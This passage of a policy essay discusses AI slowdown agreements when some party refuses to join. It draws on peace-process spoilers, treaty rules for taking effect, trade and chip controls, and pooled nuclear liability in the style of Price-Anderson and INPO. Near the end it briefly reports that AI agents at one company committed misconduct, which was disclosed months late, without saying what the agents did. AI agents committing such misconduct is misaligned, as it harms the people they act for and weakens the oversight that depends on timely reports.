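Many people on both sides assume it would. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, and the July statement said no company or country could easily slow down alone. Polborn's model, in which risk depends only on the least careful competitor, supports this view. But if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a refusal by a company far behind matters little until it catches up.

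A simple calculation shows how much time that allows. Suppose the refuser is L months behind and continues at full speed, while everyone else slows to a fraction r of full speed. The refuser catches up after

L / (1 − r) months

If Cedar is nine months behind and the others slow to half speed, Cedar catches up after 18 months. In that time the others make nine months of progress, so the slowdown delays the frontier by nine months. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, Cedar takes 36 months to catch up, but the delay is still nine months. The delay equals Cedar's initial lag, L, however much the others slow down.

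A single refusal therefore limits how much time a slowdown can provide. Amodei wanted a year or two, but he wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, so a slowdown that China refused to join would fall well short of his goal. This limit also explains why he combined the slowdown with controls on chips and distillation, which would increase L but make Chinese agreement less likely.

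Meta's refusal probably matters less for now. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored the standard version of Muse Wonder at 44 on its index in November, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. There is no reliable way to convert that gap into months. Customers, researchers and investors might move to a company that refused to slow down, which would help it catch up sooner. But a company that advances partly by copying the leaders would have less to copy if they slowed down.

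A refusal by Washington has a different effect from a refusal by a competitor, which could catch up while others slowed down. Companies can admit outside evaluators and delay their own models without the government's help. Agreeing on a common limit would be much harder while competition law might forbid it and no public authority was willing to enforce it.

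## Agreements that can work when some refuse

If an agreement needs everyone's consent, any party can block it. Negotiators can try to persuade or pressure the refuser, and Stedman's cases from the 1990s show how these approaches fared in civil wars. They can also write the agreement so that it works without the refuser, as in several environmental and arms control treaties.

### What custodians did about spoilers

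Stedman found that the custodians of peace agreements used three strategies with spoilers. *Inducement* gives the spoiler what it asks for, such as protection, money or recognition. *Socialization* sets standards of acceptable behaviour and uses rewards, penalties and persuasion to get the spoiler to meet them. *Coercion* punishes the spoiler or limits the damage it can do. Custodians rarely used force. More often they threatened to withdraw, or announced that the process would go ahead on schedule with or without the spoiler, which Stedman called the "departing train" strategy.

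Stephen Stedman thought inducement suited limited spoilers, if the other parties could accept their demands. Greedy spoilers needed long-term socialization, sometimes with coercion, because concessions alone would encourage them to ask for more. For total spoilers he recommended only force or the "departing train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead without them.

Inducement worked in Mozambique, though not by itself. RENAMO boycotted the peace process for three months after signing the 1992 agreement. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, had $15 million from Italy to help RENAMO become a political party, and he used it to reward compliance. Neighbouring leaders also met RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, and treated him as a legitimate national politician, a status he badly wanted. But RENAMO kept making new demands, and Ajello's threats to withdraw became less believable as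 the 1994 election approached, because the UN had already spent $800 million. When Dhlakama tried to boycott the vote, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned him that they would not tolerate obstruction, and he gave way.

In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge signed the 1991 peace agreement and then refused to disarm. It wanted the UN to expel ethnic Vietnamese civilians and dismantle the existing administration. The head of the UN mission, Yasushi Akashi, rejected both demands, went ahead with elections and left the Khmer Rouge free to rejoin the peace process. Peacekeepers moved to protect the vote, and China and Thailand, which both had influence over the Khmer Rouge, supported holding it. The Khmer Rouge increased its attacks but did not launch an offensive against the May 1993 election, and by 1997 it had largely fallen apart.

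The UN then depended on the parties that had stayed in the process. One was the State of Cambodia, the faction that ran the existing administration. Its police intimidated and killed opponents during the campaign, and Akashi did little to stop them. When the faction lost the election, it threatened to break up the country and gained more power than its votes justified. In July 1997 it attacked its coalition partner and took control.

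Angola shows the harm that misjudging a spoiler's aims can do. After Savimbi rejected the 1992 election result, American diplomats in Angola thought he wanted complete power and advised an ultimatum backed by force. Officials in Washington, where Savimbi had long-standing friends, thought he only wanted a better deal and pressed the Angolan government to share power with him. Stedman argues that this convinced Savimbi he could get away with returning to war. Savimbi resumed negotiations in November 1993, after the Angolan army had pushed him back and the UN had imposed sanctions.

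In Rwanda, the UN's threat to withdraw persuaded President Habyarimana to agree on 6 April 1994 to install the power-sharing government. Assassins killed him that night, and the genocide began. The UN had overlooked how the threat would affect the CDR, although in January its force commander had passed on a warning that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the UN out.

Money may explain some of these results as well as motives do. RENAMO would have had no independent income if it had returned to war, whereas Savimbi controlled diamond mines. This fits Greenhill and Major's view that a party's opportunities matter more than its type.

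The departing train strategy is probably the most useful of these for AI, because it depends least on knowing what the refuser wants. Alder and Birch could answer Cedar's objections to common tests, set a starting date, and begin without Cedar while leaving it free to join. This would fail if the tests were of little use unless Cedar took part.

### Who could be the custodian for AI

The UN was the main custodian in all of Stedman's cases, but it would have little power over AI companies or the states that host them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, notes that the UN generally can't override states on technology and lacks the expertise to keep up with it. The paper recommends giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis, and more money. Britain's institute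 began with £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than major AI laboratories spend in a week.

Other proposals would create a new body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the United States and China in charge through an executive council that could later admit other states. This reflects the current distribution of power, but the two governments best able to wreck the agreement would also judge whether anyone had broken it.

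In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). It might oversee an agreement among its members, but the US government would probably not accept it as a neutral judge of American companies.

A custodian would need access to data centres and test records, or it would have to take each party's word. It would need the standing to say publicly that a demand was unreasonable, as Akashi did with the Khmer Rouge's demands. It would need influence over something the parties wanted, such as advanced chips or access to a large market. Governments and a few companies control most of those things, so the custodian would have to rely on them for that influence, much as the UN did in the 1990s.

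That makes a spoiler's backers important. Stedman thought a government that had backed a spoiler could be the custodian's best source of pressure or its biggest problem. The government that hosts an AI developer would be in the same position, since it could make the developer comply or protect it from the consequences of refusing.

Custodians also have biases. Stedman found that people who had worked hard on a settlement tended to keep assuming good faith, and that UN missions often came to judge themselves by a single achievement, such as holding an election. The custodian of an AI agreement who measured success by the number of signatories might overlook cheating to avoid losing one. Keeping the inspectors separate from the officials who recruit members would help.

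### Entry-into-force rules

Treaty drafters can limit a refuser's power by not requiring its signature. The test-ban treaty takes effect only if all 44 of its listed states ratify it. Even if each had a 0.95 probability of ratifying, the probability of all 44 ratifying would be only about 0.10. If any 40 were enough, the probability of the treaty taking effect would be about 0.93.

Those figures assume that each state decides independently. If 43 states would follow the United States, the treaty's chances would equal the chance of American ratification. The calculation also treats refusal as random. A state that wants the treaty to fail can refuse deliberately, and one that only wants a better deal can demand large concessions for the last signature.

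The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a more flexible rule for taking effect. It needed 55 ratifications, including those of industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced about 36%, refused to ratify, but the treaty still took effect in 2005.

But the American refusal made the remaining countries' ratifications more valuable. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that Canada and Japan then insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land, which weakened the treaty. Russia had about 17% of the emissions, so the others could no longer reach 55% without it.

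A similar rule for AI might require ratification by states that host a certain share of the world's AI computing power. The United States hosts more than half, so any threshold above 50% would give it a veto. A lower threshold would remove the veto, but a treaty limiting the most advanced AI systems would achieve little without the country that builds most of them.

An agreement can instead set different ratification thresholds for different duties. Incident reporting could begin as soon as two states had ratified, while limits on development could wait until every state with a leading developer had joined. A state that refused to join could then block the limits but not the reporting. The early members would not have to slow down while their rivals continued, though they might wait a long time for the limits.

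### Leaving a forum that one state can block

Governments blocked by a veto can negotiate in another forum. In 1996 the members of a UN weapons convention that works by consensus agreed on only modest restrictions on landmines. That October, Canada invited any government that wanted a full ban to sign one by the end of 1997. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let them settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, the others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty without the United States in December 1997. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications to take effect, and it did so in March 1999.

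Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It began separate talks in 2007 after the consensus forum failed to agree to negotiate a ban. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty, which took effect in August 2010 after 30 ratifications.

The countries that made these treaties avoided the veto by going ahead without the most powerful states. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined either one. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A dangerous outsider can therefore weaken an agreement years later by making its members feel unsafe.

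This method would suit AI rules that are useful even if the leading powers don't join, such as limits on how members' own police and armies use AI. But if a hundred countries without a leading developer agreed on a maximum size for training runs, the limit would restrain hardly anyone.

### Starting with a committed group

A group can also begin with the states or companies that want the most cooperation and admit others later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) note that many international organisations started small and expanded. They argue that this can produce deeper cooperation than admitting everyone at the start, because the keenest members set the terms.

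Suppose five AI developers vote on how many tests each new model must pass, and their preferences are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If all five vote, the middle preference wins and they adopt 6 tests. If the three strictest vote first, they adopt 8 and can then offer the others membership on those terms. Once all five have joined, three of them would prefer 6 to 8, so the founders also need a rule that at least four members must agree to any change.

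The European Economic Community developed roughly this way. Six countries founded it in 1957, while Britain stayed out and helped create a looser free-trade group. Britain later decided it was better off inside and joined in 1973, accepting many rules it had not helped write. It then spent years trying to renegotiate them, and it left the European Union in 2020. Countries that join late may accept the terms but remain unhappy with them.

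The founders may also write rules that suit themselves, such as tests that only large developers could afford. Giving smaller developers a say in the drafting would slow the founders down but would make later refusals easier to judge.

Another risk is that two groups form. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Pax Silica, a US-led coalition based on shared interests in supply chains, while China now hosts the new AI organisation in Shanghai. If each group set its own safety standards, developers and smaller countries could choose the weaker ones.

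### Restricting trade with non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Its *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to stop importing the first group of these chemicals from non-members in 1990, and to stop exporting to them in 1993. It also provided for a ban on importing products that contain the chemicals.

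Without such a rule, factories in non-member countries could expand as members cut production, a problem economists call leakage. Trade restrictions prevent leakage, so members benefit from imposing them, which makes the threat to do so believable. Barrett reports that members never had to carry out the threat because making it was enough.

The threat of a trade ban gets stronger as more countries join the agreement. Suppose complying would cost a country $3 billion a year, and losing all its imports would cost it $10 billion. If members supply 20% of those imports, a ban costs the country $2 billion and it stays out. Once they supply more than 30%, joining is cheaper. In practice the threshold would be higher, because the country could replace some of the lost imports by buying from other non-members.

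Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members. Barrett later tested the idea in an experimental game. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he concluded that the Paris climate accord, unlike the Montreal Protocol, gives countries too little assurance that others will do their part.

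Barrett acknowledges that ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. It harmed every country, substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. He also warns that the most severe penalties are often the least believable, and that enforcing an unfair treaty could start a trade war. Members may even weaken the rules to avoid facing the penalties themselves.

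Others must also be able to impose the penalty. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part. By contrast, when the United States kept illegal steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

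For AI, advanced chips are the obvious goods to restrict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to non-member states. Few companies can make these chips, so members could control the supply more easily than they could control software.

The drafters could borrow an exception from the Montreal Protocol, which lets members trade with a non-member if they determine that it fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to prove it. Under a similar rule, a state that rejected an AI treaty on principle but met its safety standards could still buy chips. This would separate holdouts that object to signing from those that object to the limits.

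The Montreal Protocol also shows a limit of chip controls. Its negotiators considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and experts concluded that this was impractical. It would be at least as hard to tell whether a piece of software or a drug design came from a forbidden AI system, so a non-member that already had enough chips could keep selling what it made with them.

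The threat would also fail if the target expected to lose access to chips either way. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, before any safety treaty existed. If China expected those restrictions to continue after it joined a treaty, it would have little reason to join. The members would have to promise to supply chips to countries that complied, which an American government trying to stay ahead of China might not want to do.

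### Paying or rewarding members

Some countries stay out of a treaty because they can't afford to comply. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to comply, and from 1990 richer members essentially paid those countries' compliance costs. Barrett puts the total contributions at $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Payments can backfire if they reward the wrong thing. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas they produced while making a refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to produce more HFC-23. A fund that paid AI developers for each dangerous training run they cancelled would similarly encourage them to plan such runs.

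Access may be a stronger incentive than money to join an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Companies that join a testing agreement could get early warning of security flaws that other members find.

An inside spoiler would welcome these benefits. In Angola, Savimbi's forces used the peace agreement as cover to spread soldiers around the country and hide weapons. Members of an AI agreement should therefore prefer rewards that they can stop. Offering time on chips in another member's data centre is safer than handing over the chips, because the host can end access if the user cheats. Paying as each commitment is met, as Ajello did in Mozambique, would also let members stop rewarding a cheater.

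### When partial membership is enough

Whether an agreement can survive a refusal depends on what the refuser can do to its members. An agreement to slow down is vulnerable because an outsider can catch up and take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would last until the next closest competitor caught up, probably after a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

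Shared testing, by contrast, can help the developers who take part even when others refuse. If Alder and Birch exchange tests, each can find faults in its own models whether or not Cedar takes part. Incident reporting also keeps most of its value. If eight of ten developers report their failures, each learns from seven others instead of nine. The loss would be greater if the two that refused had the worst failures, or if they used the members' published reports to win over the members' customers.

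UN Today draws a similar distinction. It doubts that a comprehensive AI treaty is realistic, because AI is so hard to define, measure and monitor that verification is nearly impossible. It suggests that major powers could instead agree on risk thresholds, evaluation standards and incident reporting. But *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

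Parties may disagree less if verification concentrates on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, so inspectors could track chips or build controls into them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty in which training above a certain amount of computation triggers oversight. Computation is much easier to measure than a model's danger, but it is an imperfect guide to that danger.

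Scher and colleagues' draft is much stricter. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models that existed in 2025 had already exceeded the higher limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 at the time, would have to be in a monitored facility.

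The draft agreement also restricts some research, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computation. Enforcing these restrictions would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. A state could hide a small research team much more easily than a large data centre, so this part of the agreement would be the hardest to verify.

The draft combines most of the methods above to deal with states that refuse to join. The United States and China would start the agreement, and other states would join for the benefits or under pressure from sanctions, visa bans and chip controls. As a last resort, members could disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence. As with other threats of sabotage, the risk is that members might attack a project they had misunderstood.

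The plan could probably survive a small state's refusal, but not Washington's or Beijing's. The paper acknowledges that the political will for the plan does not yet exist, and it includes a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. The early stages would be more useful if they included measures that work with few members, so that the effort isn't wasted if the later stages never come.

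### Preparing an agreement for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding rules for the most advanced AI are close to impossible under present conditions, but that a serious crisis could change this. They want governments to draft treaties in advance. The treaties would fix the main duties, allow other parts to vary with the type of crisis, and rely on existing institutions for enforcement. Governments would also agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, that would trigger a response.

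Their example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. The United States led work on a draft that was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. No sudden disaster brought about the agreement, so it is better evidence that having a draft ready helps than that a crisis does.

A crisis does not reliably produce cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks, with the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people but led to few lasting arrangements for similar threats. They concluded that agreement is most likely when the problem is undeniable, it harms all major powers about equally, and trusted experts and institutions already exist. If the harm is unequal, governments can blame one another or look for an advantage.

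This is a serious difficulty for AI, because accidents that mainly hurt one developer would most tempt competitors to exploit them and are also among the least likely to produce an agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face, four months after the paper appeared, roughly fits this pattern. It led to many calls for restraint and to voluntary promises, but no binding treaty. It also did limited damage, so it is weak evidence of what would follow a catastrophe.

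In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting, and say that crises are not desirable. But a government that dislikes regulation could use their argument as an excuse to wait, and the first crisis bad enough to change its mind might be too severe to recover from.

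Several kinds of actor could exploit the period after an accident. If Birch had an accident, Alder could present a finished draft that banned Birch's type of system but not its own. Wilkinson and colleagues see an advantage in how a crisis weakens vetoes and speeds up decisions, but faster decisions would also give other parties less time to notice a self-serving clause. A government could blame a rival state before investigators knew the cause, or keep emergency powers over AI companies long after the danger had passed. A spoiler could instead stall by disputing the cause until public attention moved on. Someone might even stage an incident, because published red lines would show what kind of event to fake.

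Drafting the emergency rules before an accident reduces some of these risks. At that point, neither Alder nor Birch knows which of them will have one, so both have a reason to want fair terms. After an accident at Birch, Alder knows that harsh terms will mostly hurt Birch. The draft could also require an independent technical body to confirm that someone had crossed a red line before the rules took effect.

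Governments could make those rules expire after a year unless the members renewed them. This would limit the harm from a bad clause or an abuse of power, but a spoiler would only need to hold out for a year. Reporting and inspection duties are less open to abuse than emergency limits on development, so they could continue after the limits expired.

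## Rules that remove the gain from a rival's accident

Members are less likely to undermine an agreement if they can't profit from one another's failures. Pooled liability can reduce that profit. If Alder has to help pay when Birch's system harms patients, it has a reason to warn Birch about a fault instead of waiting for Birch's customers to leave. US nuclear power companies have worked under a similar rule for decades.

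### How nuclear companies share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out what nuclear companies owe the public after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called *retrospective premiums* because companies owe them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the site's insurance and the premiums would together provide about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5% surcharge.

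Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the remaining $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe roughly $530 million for an accident at someone else's plant, however safe its own plants were. It would pay over two years, because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the coverage includes accidents caused by sabotage, so a company that sabotaged a competitor's reactor would have to help pay for the damage.

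No US accident has been costly enough to trigger the retrospective premiums. The largest payments, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Congress had introduced the premiums four years earlier, but at only $5 million per reactor, and they don't seem to have brought the companies together. Joseph Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about how the accident changed the industry, that officials remembered each company before 1979 as an "island unto itself".

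### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979 the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and help them improve. They pay for it, and their chief executives make up most of its board. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20, many on loan from other companies. Once a year its president told the assembled chief executives every site's score, from 1 (the best) to 5. A chief executive whose site scored a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. Executives who thought another company was taking too much risk sometimes offered to lend it staff.

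INPO's grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders, is the only provider of the insurance plants must carry for damage on their own sites. It charges less for sites with top grades and expects its members to belong to INPO. It can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it needs the money, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but suspension would have made it hard for a company to get insurance, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

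INPO gained authority slowly and with the government's help. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the federal regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

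The companies cooperated mainly because they expected to suffer from one another's accidents. Jeff Place of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) still makes this argument to new reactor companies. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), he says that a serious event at any plant "creates challenges for the entire industry". Most utilities also had little to gain from one another's accidents because their territories were fixed. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) notes that some utilities now compete and still share safety information. But AI developers compete for nearly all their customers, so an AI pool would have a much larger gain to offset.

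### Whether nuclear plants became safer

US nuclear plants have performed much better since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven, according to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reported large falls in radiation exposure and in how often plants activated their safety systems. In the regulator's latest ratings, for 2025, only five reactors needed some extra inspection and none needed more than that, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

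It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and companies had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. No comparable group of US plants operated outside INPO. It is even harder to say how much the retrospective premiums contributed, because no company has ever had to pay one.

INPO also missed extensive corrosion on the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, discovered in 2002. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at a US plant since Three Mile Island. The regulator failed too, because it had let the plant delay the shutdown that would have allowed an inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether an industry-funded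 body can be impartial.

### How large an AI pool would have to be

If n companies share the damage equally, the formula for a rival's net gain becomes

G = sV + T − qB − eH − H/n

The last term is the payment to the pool. In the earlier example, an accident at Birch did $5 billion of damage and left Alder $1.9 billion better off. If Alder, Birch and three other companies split the cost of that damage equally, each pays $1 billion, and Alder's gain falls to $0.9 billion. The table shows how the result changes with the damage and the number of members if everything else stays the same.

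| Damage | Members | Alder pays the pool | Alder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5 | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $10 billion | 5 | $2 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| $10 billion | 10 | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $20 billion | 10 | $2 billion | −$0.4 billion |

With five members, Alder breaks even when the damage is about $9.1 billion and it pays about $1.8 billion. With ten, the damage has to reach about $16.7 billion. Each member's payment therefore matters more than the pool's total size. Adding members makes the pool better at compensating victims but gives each member less reason to care about the others' safety.

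A limit on payments weakens the effect further. If no member had to pay more than $1 billion, Alder would still gain from any accident that did less than $50 billion of damage.

Pools also work least well for moderate-sized accidents, which are the ones most likely to benefit a rival. The pool would have to charge Alder $1.9 billion to cancel its gain from the $5 billion accident. Five such payments would raise $9.5 billion, almost twice the damage. The members could agree to spend the surplus on safety research, but they would probably resist paying more than the victims had lost.

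Very large accidents raise the opposite problem, because the members might be unable to pay. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 AI risks by late 2030. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate was at least 10% if developers and governments took no extra precautions. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest how large a pool might need to be. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Five companies sharing a $100 billion loss would owe $20 billion each, and the nuclear scheme would cover only about a sixth of the total. Critics of Price-Anderson call its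 limit on liability a subsidy, since it protects companies from the full cost of the worst accidents.

### How a pool can make members less careful

Suppose Birch could spend $200 million on a precaution that makes a $5 billion accident ten percentage points less likely. If Birch has to pay for all the damage, the precaution saves it an expected $500 million and is worth buying. If Birch has to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the expected saving falls to $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Birch might still buy it to avoid losing customers, but customers may not leave when an accident harms only outsiders, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

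One remedy is to make the company responsible for the accident pay the first part of the damage itself, as nuclear sites do through their own insurance. If Birch had to pay the first $3 billion and a fifth of the rest, the precaution would save it $340 million and so be worth buying. But the more of the damage Birch pays for, the less the pool reduces Alder's gain. Alder's payment would fall from $1 billion to $0.4 billion, so its gain from the accident would rise from $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion.

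Premiums that reflect each company's risk avoid some of this conflict. Birch would pay more in advance if inspectors found its precautions weak, and everyone would still contribute after an accident. This works only if the inspectors can tell which companies are dangerous. The nuclear mutual relies on INPO's inspections and a long record of similar reactors. AI insurers have no such record, and any they built would soon be out of date.

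Shared costs also give members a reason to hide one another's accidents. If Alder learns of a failure at Birch that isn't public, reporting it could cost Alder $1 billion. Alder might also argue that Birch's accident doesn't qualify for payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. If a patient dies after a doctor follows a chatbot's advice, for example, lawyers could argue for years about the cause. Someone who pays nothing either way should therefore decide which accidents qualify.

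### Insurance and strict liability for AI

Ordinary insurance is unlikely to create such a pool by itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance cover for AI agents is unintended, because existing policies neither mention nor exclude them. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. The report recommends that they exclude losses from failures of the underlying AI models for now, because three developers supply more than 80% of deployments and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. For catastrophes, it suggests a mutual insurer for the leading developers, possibly with government support.

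Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that governments would have to require this. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent or insure against damage that would bankrupt it. Trout wants a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that covers a few major developers. He would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns. As a part-owner of the mutual, Alder would have a reason to worry about Birch's precautions and a way to get them inspected.

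Trout acknowledges that insurance has a mixed record. Insurers have sometimes funded safety research and enforced good practice, but they have also charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. A mutual with a few members would not need to compete for customers, but the members might go easy on one another. Some of the people making these proposals also have a commercial interest in insurance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the longer report's co-authors include several people who work for insurers, as well as others from Anthropic, OpenAI and universities.

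*Strict liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reported growing support for it in October, after further incidents involving AI agents. Kahn warned that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

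Strict liability alone would give Birch a strong reason to be careful, but Alder would lose nothing when Birch had an accident. If the bill bankrupted Birch, Alder might gain even more. Price-Anderson combines strict rules with a pool. After a severe release of radiation, a reactor's owner must waive most of its legal defences, and other owners help pay if the damage is large enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. For AI, one 2025 proposal cited by Trout would have the leading companies share the cost of any damage that the company responsible could not pay for. That would keep Birch's incentive to be careful, but Alder would pay only when Birch ran out of money.

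### Reporting failures without helping competitors

Companies may report more failures if competitors can't exploit the reports. Since 1976, US pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before publishing the reports. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. INPO also removes the plant's name when it shares lessons from an inspection.

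Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose a voluntary AI database modelled on the aviation system, together with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. A few technical details might identify the company. Combining developers' reports with those from hospitals, software companies and other users in one database would hide each source better.

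Secrecy can also leave people in danger. Kahn reports that Anthropic told government agencies about some of its agents' misconduct months after it happened, apparently because the company had only just found the incidents in old records. The White House then ordered leading AI companies to disclose all such incidents immediately. A confidential system could handle near misses while the law required prompt warnings to anyone at risk. INPO works roughly this way. It keeps its inspection reports private, but if a company fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the regulator finds out.

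Members also need limits on how they use one another's information. INPO expects its members not to use this information for competitive advantage and to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. An AI agreement could likewise forbid Alder's sales staff to quote Birch's failure reports, though the ban would be hard to enforce if they only hinted to hospitals that Birch had problems. Any protection from lawsuits should cover only the report, not the facts behind it, because an injured patient needs Birch's original records to prove a claim.

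Outside investigators can make an accident less useful to competitors by quickly establishing what happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board leads investigations of air crashes and lets the airline and manufacturer contribute technical experts, but not their lawyers or insurers. People who sue for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators gathered. An AI investigation run this way could show Birch's partners whether a failure was due to bad luck, negligence or sabotage. Rivals' engineers would be useful on the team because few other people understand the systems, but they might learn Birch's secrets. Alder could offer experts and let the investigators decide what those experts may see.

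The leading AI companies already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may help them fix problems sooner, but the agreement has no grades like INPO's, which affect insurance, so a member that shares only minor problems loses little. The oil spill commission also warned against letting a lobbying organisation police safety. It thought the American Petroleum Institute unsuitable because the institute had long opposed stricter rules.

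### Helping a rival and sharing profits

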